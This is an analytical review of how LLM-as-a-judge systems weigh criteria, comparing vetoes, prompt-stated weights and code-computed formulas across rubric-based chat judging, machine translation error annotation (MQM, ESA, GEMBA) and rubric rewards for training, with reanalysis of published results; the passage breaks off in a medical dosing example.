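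A judge prompt can include a veto, a rule that a single error makes an answer lose, in one sentence. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) had five judges choose the better answer in each pair under three prompt wordings. The strict wording was: "A response with any material factual or instruction-following error should lose." One task asked for an eight-character password, and one of the two answers had ten characters, so under this rule it should lose. The rule doesn't determine a winner when both answers contain a material error, and the judge must decide what "material" means. Ba and colleagues tested how easily verdicts change with the wording, not which wording gives better verdicts.

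In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) gave their judge a rubric for grading accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, instruction following and formatting as Great, Ok or Bad. The answer as a whole is Great only if all six grades are Great, and Bad if any one of them is Bad, so the overall grade is in effect the lowest of the six.

If Ok is worth half as much as Great and Bad is worth nothing, no set of weights can reproduce this rule. Under the rule, an answer with five Greats and one Bad must score lower than an answer with six Oks, whichever criterion is Bad. Each of the six criteria would therefore need more than half of the total weight.

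Giving every criterion a veto also makes them all equally important. In this rubric, formatting is Bad if the answer contains "any extraneous content not requested". Under a literal reading, a correct diagnosis followed by a friendly closing line gets the same grade as a wrong diagnosis.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses vetoes more selectively. It ends the description of each all-or-nothing group of medical criteria with a failure clause, a sentence naming something that fails the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge reads the clause and returns one verdict for the group, so the judge alone applies the veto. Code then adds up the group verdicts.

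The researchers tested what the clauses do by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the score changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about 1 point, which is a rough estimate of the noise.

| Edit to the answer | Plain weighted sum | Criteria grouped | Criteria grouped and rewritten, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
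| Drop the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

With failure clauses in the prompt, the judge clearly responded when an answer recommended a needless test, but omitting the most important advice still lowered the score by only 2.2 points. The clauses also had a modest effect on training. Models trained with them scored 36.8 for making the right decision for the patient, compared with 34.5 without them, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated runs. Changing the weights in the plain sum didn't help either, as the score went from 26.0 to 25.3 (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*).

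In *Graph-Structured Rubrics*, Chen, Mu and colleagues (2026) argue that rules like these belong in code, because a judge may skip a check, apply a cap inconsistently or take steps in the wrong order. In their system, a language model turns the rubric into a fixed sequence of operations before it sees any answers. The judge then grades the individual criteria, and code applies the caps and vetoes. On four datasets, the system's scores exactly matched the reference 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points more often than a weighted sum of the same verdicts did. Some of that gain may come from the system's rounding to whole grades, and on two of the datasets the weighted sum was within one grade of the reference more often.

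*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found smaller gains. It also kept the verdicts fixed and changed only the weighting and the order of combination, but no scheme was consistently better. One reweighting improved accuracy by 0.27 points. The two results are compatible if caps and vetoes matter for some rubrics and hardly at all for others, since a veto has little effect on a dataset where few answers trigger it.

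### The Databricks case study

Xie and colleagues make the most direct case for moving weights from formulas into prompts. Two of the three researchers worked at Databricks, a data and AI company, and the study uses questions about the company's documentation.

They object that formula weights limit scale and generality, and they argue that a prompt can state a weighting algorithm as plain text. They also find LLM judges too strict about small omissions. For example, when a developer asks about a feature, the judge may reject a good answer for leaving out the release date.

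The argument conflates the problem of detecting different kinds of error with the question of where to keep their weights. A metric such as ROUGE cannot distinguish a release date from a key instruction, and this would be true wherever the weights were kept. A judge could equally well label each missing fact and let code subtract the points. The prompt's contribution is to have the judge decide which facts are important for each question. The study includes no formula-based metric, so it doesn't test the claim about scale and generality.

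The prompt defines a fact as any verifiable piece of information and divides facts into three classes:

- Critical facts directly address the question, and an answer without them is much weaker.
- Supporting facts add context but are not strictly necessary for a correct answer.
- Trivial facts are minor details that an answer can omit without penalty.

The judge then follows six steps:

1. Compare the factual content of the answer with that of a reference answer.
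2. Identify the critical and supporting facts in the reference and check whether the answer contains them.
3. Allow the answer to contain other relevant facts.
4. Allow it to omit trivial facts without penalty.
5. Compute the results, which are the similarity in meaning, the share of facts matched, the missed facts of each class, a final score and an explanation.
6. Return the results in a structured format.

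Suppose the reference answer names the setting that turns on a feature, adds that only administrators can change it, and mentions the version in which it appeared. An answer should lose a lot for omitting the setting and nothing for omitting the version. The judge has to decide how much to deduct for omitting the administrator restriction, because the algorithm has tiers but no formula for the final score, and its only exact weight is the zero for trivial facts. The steps also don't cover false facts, although a wrong setting could do more harm than a missing one.

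Xie and colleagues tested the prompt on 192 questions, averaging 21 words, with answers that averaged 139 words. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote the answers with the help of retrieved documentation. First, a version of GPT-4o customised for this dataset judged them without the new prompt. Then five models judged them again with the new prompt. The number of answers on which judge and human agreed follows from the percentages:

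| Judge | Agreement with humans | Answers agreed on, of 192 | Gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customised GPT-4o, original prompt (baseline) | 85.9% | 165 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 170 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.1% | 171 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.8% | 180 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 181 | 16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.8% | 184 | 19 |

The five judges average 92.3 percent, which is 6.4 points above the baseline.

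### What else could explain the gain

Chance could explain the smallest gain, which was GPT-4o mini's. All the judges assessed the same answers, so a gain can be tested by counting how many verdicts moved towards the human one and how many moved away. In the best case for GPT-4o mini, five moved towards it and none moved away. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a result that lopsided would still occur about 6 percent of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the three largest gains. Llama 3.1 405B disagreed with the humans on 12 answers and the baseline on 27. Even if the two sets of answers did not overlap, an imbalance of 27 to 12 would arise by chance only about once in 40 times.

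The larger gains probably reflect a real improvement, but the design cannot show that the weighting caused it, because the model and the prompt both changed and the answers went through a second round of judging. No model judged the answers with both the old prompt and the new one, so nobody knows how Mixtral would have done without the tiers. With the same new prompt, agreement varied by 7.3 points between models, which is more than the average gain.

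Besides adding weights, the new prompt also required a fact-by-fact comparison with the reference, a structured reply and an explanation. Any of these might help a judge that had previously given an overall impression.

Leniency could produce the same pattern. The researchers complained that judges reject too many good answers, and a judge that becomes more lenient about everything will correct those mistakes without weighing anything. If the human judges had accepted 184 of the 192 answers, a judge that accepted all of them would have reached 95.8 percent, the same as Mixtral. Xie and colleagues do not report how many answers the humans accepted, and their measure does not correct for chance.

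Their significance test doesn't settle the matter. It is an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would produce. The groups were the five models' scores with the new prompt. The result was highly significant (F = 10.3), and follow-up comparisons showed that GPT-4o mini scored differently from each of the other four models, which did not differ significantly from one another.

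The test compared the models' scores, not how often they agreed with the humans. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B had significantly different scores, but their counts of agreement with the humans differed by only one answer. Mixtral's scores did not differ significantly from Llama 3.1 70B's, although Mixtral agreed with the humans on 13 more answers. The test did not include the baseline or any version of the prompt without weights.

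Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single dataset and wrote the prompts by hand, and that the approach may be hard to scale until someone tests it more widely. This doubt about scale weakens their argument against formulas, since scale was one of their two objections.

### A control that would isolate the weighting

A better experiment would keep the judge, the answers and the number of rounds the same and change only what the prompt contains about importance. Each of the five models would judge every answer with each of these prompts:

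| Prompt | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Original | The baseline instructions |
| Equal | The six-step comparison and structured reply, with every fact counting the same |
| Tolerant | The equal prompt, plus an instruction to be generous about omissions of any kind |
| Tiered | The published prompt |
| Reversed | The published prompt with the critical and trivial classes swapped |

The gain from the original prompt to the equal one would measure the effect of the structure, and the gain from the equal prompt to the tiered one would measure the effect of the weighting. If weighing facts does more than make the judge lenient, this second gain should exceed the gain from the tolerant prompt. If the judge follows the tiers at all, agreement should fall with the reversed prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a partial model for this in its comparison of failure clauses, which removed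 the clauses from the judge's text and otherwise left the training set-up unchanged.

Edited answers would show more clearly whether a judge weighs facts by importance. The test would use two copies of a complete answer, one without a critical fact and one without a trivial fact. A judge that has become lenient will accept both copies, and an overly strict judge will reject both. Only a judge that weighs the facts will reject the first and accept the second. This helps because, with just 192 answers, a true difference of three percentage points is about six answers, and a few changes in the opposite direction would be enough to hide it.

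It might be possible to compare prompt weights with formula weights without any new judging. The published prompt already has the judge report the missed facts of each class alongside its final score. If someone saved those replies, code could recompute every score from the missed facts with fixed weights, then compare both sets of scores with the human verdicts. This would test both methods on identical findings, which is the comparison needed to assess the argument against formulas.

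### One sentence for each kind of question

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, ran a cleaner test of a simpler instruction, with newer judges. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, a judge benchmark covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following and safety. Each example has a question and four answers, one of them correct. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and gets the example right only if the correct answer scores higher than all the others, so a tie for the top score counts as a mistake.

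The standard prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, creativity and level of detail. Lail and Markham added one category-specific sentence to that list. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning is valid, the steps are correct and the final answer is accurate. For safety, they told it to focus on whether the answer properly refuses harmful requests. They finalized the sentences before collecting any data, so they could not adjust them to suit the results.

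| Judge | Overall | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 71.7 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 34.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4, with the sentence | 74.7 | 77.9 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 32.1 | 90.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the sentence | 74.1 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 84.7 |

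Accuracy is the percentage of examples judged correctly. Adding the sentence raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy by 3.0 points and Sonnet's by 1.8, and increased model fees by about a tenth. The gain for GPT-5.4 is only about half as large as the one in the Databricks study, but it is better evidence for the added instruction than anything in that study because the model, the answers and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

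On mathematics, the same sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.0 points and lowered Sonnet's by 7.2, a split that the averages don't show. With only 183 mathematics examples, each of those scores is uncertain by six or seven points. But Sonnet's drop was larger when Lail and Markham removed much of the noise by having the judges score every answer eight times and averaging the results. Its accuracy fell from 89.0 to 75.3 percent, while GPT-5.4's rose from 74.9 to 79.2. An instruction that sounds right can therefore make a judge worse, and a prompt author who tests it on one model cannot assume that it will help another.

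A change in procedure that has nothing to do with priorities can raise accuracy by more than Xie and colleagues' gain in the Databricks result. Averaging eight scores from the standard prompt, with no new instruction, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points. Xie and colleagues didn't average scores, so their second round may not have had the same effect.

It is also unclear whether the sentence works as a weight. It gives the judge a focus but contains no instruction to discount creativity or detail, which stay on the list. GPT-5.4's rate of ties fell by 3 points, from 20.4 to 17.4 percent, and its accuracy rose by the same amount, so the sentence may mainly have helped the model separate answers it would otherwise have scored the same.

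A natural control would be to attach the one-sentence criterion for the wrong category and see whether the gain disappears. Lail and Markham ran that kind of control for another technique, showing the judge a scored example first. An example from a different category helped exactly as much as a comparable one from the same category. Nobody has yet shown whether matching the category matters for the one-sentence criteria.

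The benchmark also supplies the category of every question. A judge of real conversations would have to identify the category first, and many requests belong to more than one. For example, a question about the safe dose of a drug for a child's weight involves factuality, mathematics and safety. If the prompt has three sentences that each name a different focus, the judge has to decide which focus takes priority.

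## Translation scoring when the model marks the errors

Prompts and formulas are easier to compare in translation than in chat, because a judge can mark separate errors and MQM already has a formula for adding them up. Researchers have tried three main methods. The model can return a single score, list the errors and let code compute the score, or list the errors and then give its own score.

### A single score from 0 to 100

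Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann of Microsoft introduced the GEMBA prompt in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality* (2023). They gave a GPT model a source text and its translation, with or without a human reference, and asked for a score. One version of the prompt hardly describes the scale, while another describes points along it, from "No meaning preserved" to "Perfect meaning and grammar". Neither version specifies how many points to deduct for an error.

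GEMBA ranked whole systems well. On WMT's 2022 test set, GPT-3.5 put 86.5 percent of system pairs in the same order as human MQM scores did, compared with 70.8 percent for BLEU and 85.0 percent for the best learned metric. It was weaker at comparing translations of the same passage. For English–German, its accuracy was 55.2 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for the best learned metric.

Coarse scores are probably part of the problem. Fernandes and colleagues gave a GEMBA prompt to Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 models, which almost always output one of a few scores, such as 0, 50, 90 or 95. When the prompt included a single example with a score of 79, which PaLM-2 had never produced before, 79 began to dominate its scores. A model that copies numbers this readily is probably not adding up deductions for separate errors.

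### Errors from the model, arithmetic from code

In Error Analysis Prompting (EAPrompt), the model identifies the errors in a translation before scoring it. Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The models they used are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it tests several steps of the process separately.

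EAPrompt uses two queries. In the first, the model sees a worked example and lists the major and minor errors in a translation. In the second, it counts them. Code then computes the score:

$$\text{score} = -w\,n_{\text{major}} - n_{\text{minor}}$$

Lu and colleagues used WMT's 2022 data, with 106,758 segments from 54 systems translating English into German and Russian, and Chinese into English. The table gives the percentage of system pairs that each judge ranked correctly when it was also given a reference translation.

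| Judge | Direct score (GEMBA) | Errors listed, then scored by code (EAPrompt) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86.5 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.1 | 85.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.7 | 84.0 |

Fernandes and colleagues' system counts for the same test set imply 274 pairs, so GPT-3.5 got about 250 right instead of 237. On single passages, accuracy rose in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.5 to 4.8 points, and fell by 1.0 in the other. The advantage was small for GPT-4, the strongest model tested, whose rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.449 to 0.460 on a sample of 600 Chinese–English translations.

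Lu and colleagues then varied two features of the prompt, using Mixtral and Llama 2. The model either listed the errors as separate items or described them in a paragraph, and it counted them either in the same reply or in a second one.

| Judge | Direct score | Items, one query | Items, two queries | Paragraph, one query | Paragraph, two queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.7 | 60.2 | 84.0 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
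| Llama 2 70B | 74.1 | 56.9 | 85.4 | 62.0 | 84.7 |

When asked to itemise errors in a single query, both models did worse than when they only gave a score, so asking for errors was not enough to produce the gain. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model judges more accurately when each query contains only one task.

The wording of the combined prompt may also be a cause, because it tells the model to identify the errors but ends by telling it to output only two numbers and no other information. A model that follows the last instruction will leave out the list of errors. Code applied the weights in every version except the direct score, so the comparison is about counting errors.

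The second query was almost unnecessary. Lu and colleagues replaced it with a regular expression, a text-matching rule that finds the numbered items under each heading. System-level accuracy fell by 0.4 points for Llama 2, 1.1 for GPT-3.5 and 1.2 for Mixtral, while accuracy on single passages hardly changed.

### How much the major weight matters

Lu and colleagues also varied the major weight while keeping the minor weight at 1. Accuracy fell substantially when the major weight was below 3 and barely changed at 5 and above. They conclude that the models can tell major errors from minor ones, because similar weights would do little harm if they couldn't.

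Arithmetic helps explain why accuracy levels off. If translation P has one more major error than translation Q, and Q has $d$ more minor errors than P, then P scores lower whenever the major-error weight $w$ is greater than $d$. Raising the weight from 5 to 10 therefore reverses their order only if $d$ is between 5 and 10, which should be rare in a passage of one or two sentences. Raising it from 1 to 3 affects pairs where $d$ is between 1 and 3, which are probably much more common. When whole systems are compared, a system that makes more errors of both kinds ranks lower under any weights.

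This is the only part of the study that tests the weights on their own. It supports weighting a major error several times as heavily as a minor one, but doesn't establish an exact ratio. For the main results, Lu and colleagues used the weight with the best average performance for each model, which was 6 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for the other two. This tuning probably added little, since accuracy hardly changes in that range.

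The gain over direct scoring doesn't show that weighting errors in code works better than leaving the weighting to the model. GEMBA's prompt contained no weights, severity labels or worked example, and EAPrompt added all of these along with the error list. Telling the model to deduct 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one might have produced some of the same gain, as might letting it give its own score after listing the errors.

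AutoMQM, from Fernandes and colleagues, leaves the same question open. Two sizes of PaLM-2, Bison and the larger Unicorn, either gave a direct score or listed errors, which code then weighted at 5 or 1. The first two results columns show how many of the 169 system pairs were ranked correctly. The last two show the correlation with human scores for English–German passages.

| Judge | System pairs, direct score | System pairs, error list | Correlation, direct score | Correlation, error list |
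|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bison, with reference | 146 | 142 | 0.394 | 0.369 |
| Unicorn, with reference | 146 | 148 | 0.401 | 0.432 |
| Bison, no reference | 142 | 148 | 0.355 | 0.297 |
| Unicorn, no reference | 136 | 141 | 0.275 | 0.368 |

Listing errors improved Unicorn's results on every measure, though with a reference it ranked only two more pairs of systems correctly. Results for Bison were mixed. The comparison favours AutoMQM, because its prompt included examples annotated by people and the researchers reported results from the best-performing sets of examples. The direct prompt had no examples, since adding them had almost never improved its scores.

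The models found over half of the words in major errors, but they marked too much text. Unicorn's marked passages averaged about five words, compared with two for human annotators. The extra length doesn't directly affect the score, because the formula counts errors regardless of their length.

### Severity labels and the cap at 25

Kocmi and Federmann (2023), in *GEMBA-MQM*, returned to a single query. Their prompt contains three fixed examples that work for any pair of languages, and it asks GPT-4 to label each error by category and as critical, major or minor. Code applies weights of 25, 5 and 1, which the model never sees. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *MQM-APE*, give the full formula, including a cap on the total penalty:

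$$\text{score} = \max(-25,\; -25\,n_{\text{critical}} - 5\,n_{\text{major}} - n_{\text{minor}})$$

As in Freitag's human scheme, no segment can lose more than 25 points. But Freitag's scheme has no critical label, so if GPT-4 labels a single mistranslated word critical, the code deducts 25 points where the human scheme would deduct at most 5.

The prompt still influences the weights, because its severity definitions determine which weight an error gets. In GEMBA-MQM, critical errors prevent comprehension, major errors disrupt the flow but leave the text understandable, and minor errors do neither. Suppose a translation has "Tuesday" where the source has "Thursday", but is easy to understand and reads smoothly. Under a literal reading of these definitions, the error is minor and the translation loses 1 point. Under WMT's guidelines for human annotators, the error would be major because it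 misrepresents the meaning. Changing the weight for minor errors in the code cannot fix this, since that weight also applies to errors that really are minor.

GEMBA-MQM ranked systems more accurately than any other metric in WMT's 2023 competition, with 96.5 percent of pairs correct, compared with 85.9 percent for BLEU. But on the 2022 data, it had no clear advantage over direct scoring. GPT-4's accuracy was 89.4 percent with GEMBA-MQM, and 89.8 and 87.6 percent with the two versions of the direct prompt, one of which included a reference. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 86.5 percent with GEMBA-MQM, and 86.5 and 86.9 percent with direct scoring. An error list makes a score easier to check, but these results don't suggest that it always makes the score more accurate.

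### The categories in the prompt

The choice of error categories can matter more than the choice of weights. An earlier version of GEMBA-MQM included a "locale convention" category, which covered formats for currencies, dates and names. GPT-3.5 put 32 percent of the errors it marked into this category, often wrongly. It once marked the word "Euros" as an error in a correct translation of a Czech sentence about a ticket price.

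When Kocmi and Federmann removed the category, about half of those errors moved to other categories and the rest disappeared. Accuracy rose by 1.7 points on Microsoft's own Czech and German data, but fell by 0.2 points across 15 languages and from 89.8 to 86.5 percent on the public 2022 test set. Kocmi and Federmann suspect the test set caused the large drop but don't explain how. A misused category could do little harm to a ranking if the false alarms were spread evenly across all systems, but this wouldn't explain why removing it made the ranking worse.

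*Rubric-as-Experts* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the number of categories more systematically, using two small Qwen3 models. When the prompt described more MQM subtypes, the models found more errors but also marked more correct text as wrong. The researchers therefore trained a separate program to choose up to three main categories for each translation and decide how many subtypes to describe. On Chinese–English passages, this raised the larger model's word-level correlation with human error marks by 9 points, to 32.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect. So even a prompt with no weights can affect how much a kind of error counts, because the model is more likely to find errors that the prompt describes.

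*MQM-APE* filters the errors after the model has listed them. For each error, the same model corrects the translation and compares the two versions. If the correction brings no improvement, code drops the error from the score. The effect is similar to that of a tolerance clause for trivial faults, except that the model tests each fault instead of relying on a general description. Accuracy in ranking translation systems did not fall for any of the eight models tested. Llama 3 8B, the weakest judge of the eight, gained the most, rising from 77.4 to 83.2 percent.

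### Marked errors followed by a stated score

In the third arrangement, the evaluator marks the errors and then chooses an overall score. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) developed it for human annotators in *Error Span Annotation*. Under their protocol, ESA, annotators label each error as minor or major but don't assign a category. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 while looking at their marks.

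The researchers tested ESA on English–German translations from 12 systems and one human translator. Two groups of annotators used ESA, and a third, with MQM experience, used MQM. The researchers compared the results with WMT's existing MQM annotations of the same texts. ESA and the new MQM annotations each ranked 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9 percent) in the same order as WMT's annotations. ESA was faster than MQM and didn't require MQM specialists.

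Kocmi and colleagues also used the ESA data to compare human judgement with a formula. They applied the 5-to-1 weights to the errors that the ESA annotators had marked, and the resulting scores ranked systems less accurately than the annotators' own scores did. On single segments, agreement with WMT's scores was 0.227 for the first group's own scores and 0.170 for the scores computed from their marks. For the second group, the figures were 0.250 and 0.236. This is fairly strong evidence for the annotators' judgement, because WMT's scores came from an MQM formula, which should have favoured the computed scores.

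One likely reason is that the marks leave out much of what annotators notice. The first group marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, so at least 55 percent of segments had no marks. The formula gives all of those segments the same score, but an annotator can give one of them 85 and another 98.

A count can also exaggerate an error. In one example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb for entering data. The wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, so the annotator marked two places for one mistake. The formula counts both, but the annotator could allow for the connection and gave the segment a score of 70.

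### Stated and computed scores from the same model

GEMBA-ESA uses the same procedure with a language model, which marks the errors and then scores the translation. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (Domhan and Zhu, 2025) lists GEMBA-ESA's accuracy in ranking systems on WMT's 2024 data as 85.2 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for the best metric. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) extended a variant of GEMBA-ESA with examples in several languages.

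*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of scoring with the same model. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scored 68.3 when code applied MQM's weights to its errors, and 68.1 when it was given the marked errors again and chose a score itself. Each figure averages accuracy on systems and on single passages in WMT's 2024 data. The model's own scores were no better than the formula's and took considerably more computation to produce. The marked errors for the two methods may have come from slightly different prompts, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

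Zhan and colleagues also gave the reasoning models' error lists to a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, for scoring. The results closely matched Qwen's results without the lists. Qwen may have largely ignored the errors and scored the translations on its own, so users can't assume that a score given after a list of errors is based on that list.

When Zhan and colleagues changed the weights for critical, major and minor errors to 3, 2 and 1, the average result rose by 0.23 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.33 for QwQ, and fell by 0.73 for a small version of R1. They suggest that rankings stay stable as long as worse errors have higher weights. That can't be the full explanation, because changing the ratio between the weights can also reverse a ranking. The 2 to 1 ratio between major and minor errors is in the range where accuracy fell in the EAPrompt study. The results may differ because the newer models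 sort errors into severities differently, or because the studies measured accuracy differently.

In the same study, Zhan and colleagues also moved the weights into the prompt. In their method, ThinMQM, the prompt lists how many points to deduct for each severity. They trained models on 11,960 examples built from human annotations. Each example lists the errors and then shows the calculation. QwQ's result rose from 68.3 to 72.2, and a 7B model's rose from 61.1 to 69.8. The models also wrote about 1/35 as much reasoning as before.

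These gains can't be credited to the position of the weights, because the models also learned from thousands of human judgements. Zhan and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better calibrated scores, especially for error-free translations, which the untrained models tended to mark as having errors. A fairer test would train one model to list errors and calculate the score, and another only to list errors, with code calculating the score from the second model's lists.

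### Long texts

Language models mark fewer errors per sentence in longer texts. Domhan and Zhu gave three models the same translations as single segments, whole documents and groups of five documents, which averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens (words or parts of words). When Claude 3.5 Sonnet annotated a whole document at once, its reply averaged about 300 tokens, but its replies to the separate segments added up to about 1,000. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, the accuracy of their rankings of translation systems also fell as the texts grew longer.

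If the penalty is divided by the number of words, a long text looks better simply because the model missed more of its errors. Asking the model for an overall score after the error list didn't make rankings of long texts more accurate. Domhan and Zhu got better results when they showed the model the whole document but asked it to evaluate one sentence at a time. Here, adding an overall score did help, probably because the model had a more complete list of errors to base it on. But this method can't penalise a translator for leaving out a whole sentence, because the model examines only sentences that are in the translation.

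### What the marked errors miss

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison of models and people as annotators, and it covers both MQM and ESA. It tests four models on WMT data and on an internal set of 70 language pairs. The table gives F1 scores on WMT's 2023 MQM data. A model's mark counts as correct if it overlaps with a human mark of the same severity.

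| Compared with human annotators | Major errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| Other human annotators | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Three of the models came close to human agreement on major errors, but all four were far behind on minor ones. A high weight on major errors therefore helps with these judges because it gives more influence to the labels they get right more often. It is a disadvantage when translations are good because, as Almaghout and colleagues point out, strong systems differ mainly in their minor errors, which these models identify least reliably. Other judges may do better, since these models weren't the most capable available and the researchers switched off or limited reasoning in the three with open weights.

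*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) used ESA annotations of 2,854 translations in nine language pairs. Almaghout and colleagues summarise its result by saying that people agreed with one another more than models agreed with them. In their own 70 language pairs, however, Gemini's MQM scores agreed with human scores significantly more than two people agreed with each other in 25 pairs, and significantly less in 7. They warn against concluding from this that Gemini can replace people, because agreement between the human annotators was often poor.

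The models failed most clearly on a veto rule in Almaghout and colleagues' ESA prompt, which told them to give 0 to any translation in the wrong language or variant. About 60 percent of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. Human annotators consistently gave these 0, but the models gave them high scores because the meaning was accurate.

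The models may have recognised the variant and ignored the rule, or they may have failed to recognise it. Almaghout and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their MQM test supports this, since the models were also poor at marking text in the wrong language when no veto was involved, with F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.13. If so, moving the veto into code wouldn't help unless another program identified the variant first.

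MQM's formula would also be a poor way to score these translations. Under the ESA instructions, annotators mark the whole text as one error, and the usual weights deduct only 5 points for a single major error. The score of 0 that the human annotators gave reflects the seriousness of the fault much better, because a translation in the wrong variant may be useless to the reader even if every sentence is accurate.

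## One overall score or separate verdicts added up

When a model has marked the errors in a translation, either the model or code can turn them into a score. A rubric offers the same choice. In overall scoring, the judge reads every criterion, including any statement of importance, and returns a single number. In criterion-by-criterion scoring, it returns a verdict $v_k$ between 0 and 1 on each criterion, and code combines the verdicts with the weights $w_k$, which are negative for faults:

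$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, give a worked example in which the judge rates each criterion from 0 to 4. An answer gets 4 and 2 on two positive criteria with weights of 10 and 5, and 3 on a fault with a weight of −10. Dividing the ratings by 4 gives

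$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.5 - 10 \times 0.75}{10 + 5} = 0.33$$

Without the fault, the answer would have scored 0.83.

The judge can return all the verdicts in one reply, as it does for Wu and colleagues, or assess each criterion in a separate call. Code applies the weights in both cases, so the number of calls can affect the accuracy of the verdicts but not the weights.

### The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiment

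In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared the two procedures by training models on the scores from each. They call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and the overall score implicit aggregation.

Working from reference answers, GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. For explicit aggregation, the researchers replaced the models' numbers with a hand-chosen weight for each label. The table gives the labels as defined in the instructions for medical rubrics.

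| Label | Meaning | Number from the rubric writer | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | The response is invalid without it | 5 | 1.0 |
| Important | Strongly affects quality | 3 or 4 | 0.7 |
| Optional | Nice to have | 1 or 2 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake or omission | −1 or −2 | 0.9 |

The pitfall weight is positive because the researchers meant pitfalls to be worded as things an answer does right, such as "avoids misinformation". An answer then earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake.

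For implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10. Its instructions were to consider all the criteria together and give a lower score to an answer that violated several. The prompt didn't explain the labels, so the judge's only guidance on importance was a word such as "Essential" at the start of each criterion.

In training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, wrote 16 answers to each question and GPT-4o mini scored them. The training algorithm then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

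Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It achieved relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond over training on 1-to-10 ratings from a judge with no rubric. Those figures measure the benefit of giving the judge criteria. The researchers describe the weighted sum as more controllable but sometimes brittle, and they don't state in the text how far it trailed implicit aggregation.

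Even the benefit of a rubric depended on the judge. In a smaller medical comparison, giving the judge a rubric raised the trained model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 percent with a 7B Qwen judge, but only from 24.9 to 25.0 percent with a 14B one.

### Why the overall score may have won

The hand-picked weights are one possible cause. The rubric writer was told that a response missing an essential criterion is invalid, but in the formula two important criteria outweigh an essential one. The rubric writer also gave pitfalls 1 or 2 points and essential criteria 5, but the formula weights them almost equally.

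One published rubric shows what can go wrong. It covers a patient with dangerously acidic blood, for whom the standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate. The reference answer recommends only about 150 units in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (the calculation and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

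Suppose answer C recommends the full 780 units, and the judge gives it credit for the calculation, the working, the patient's data and the interpretation of the blood test. Answer D recommends 150 units and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

| | Criteria met | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer C, unsafe dose | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 |
| Answer D, safe dose | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

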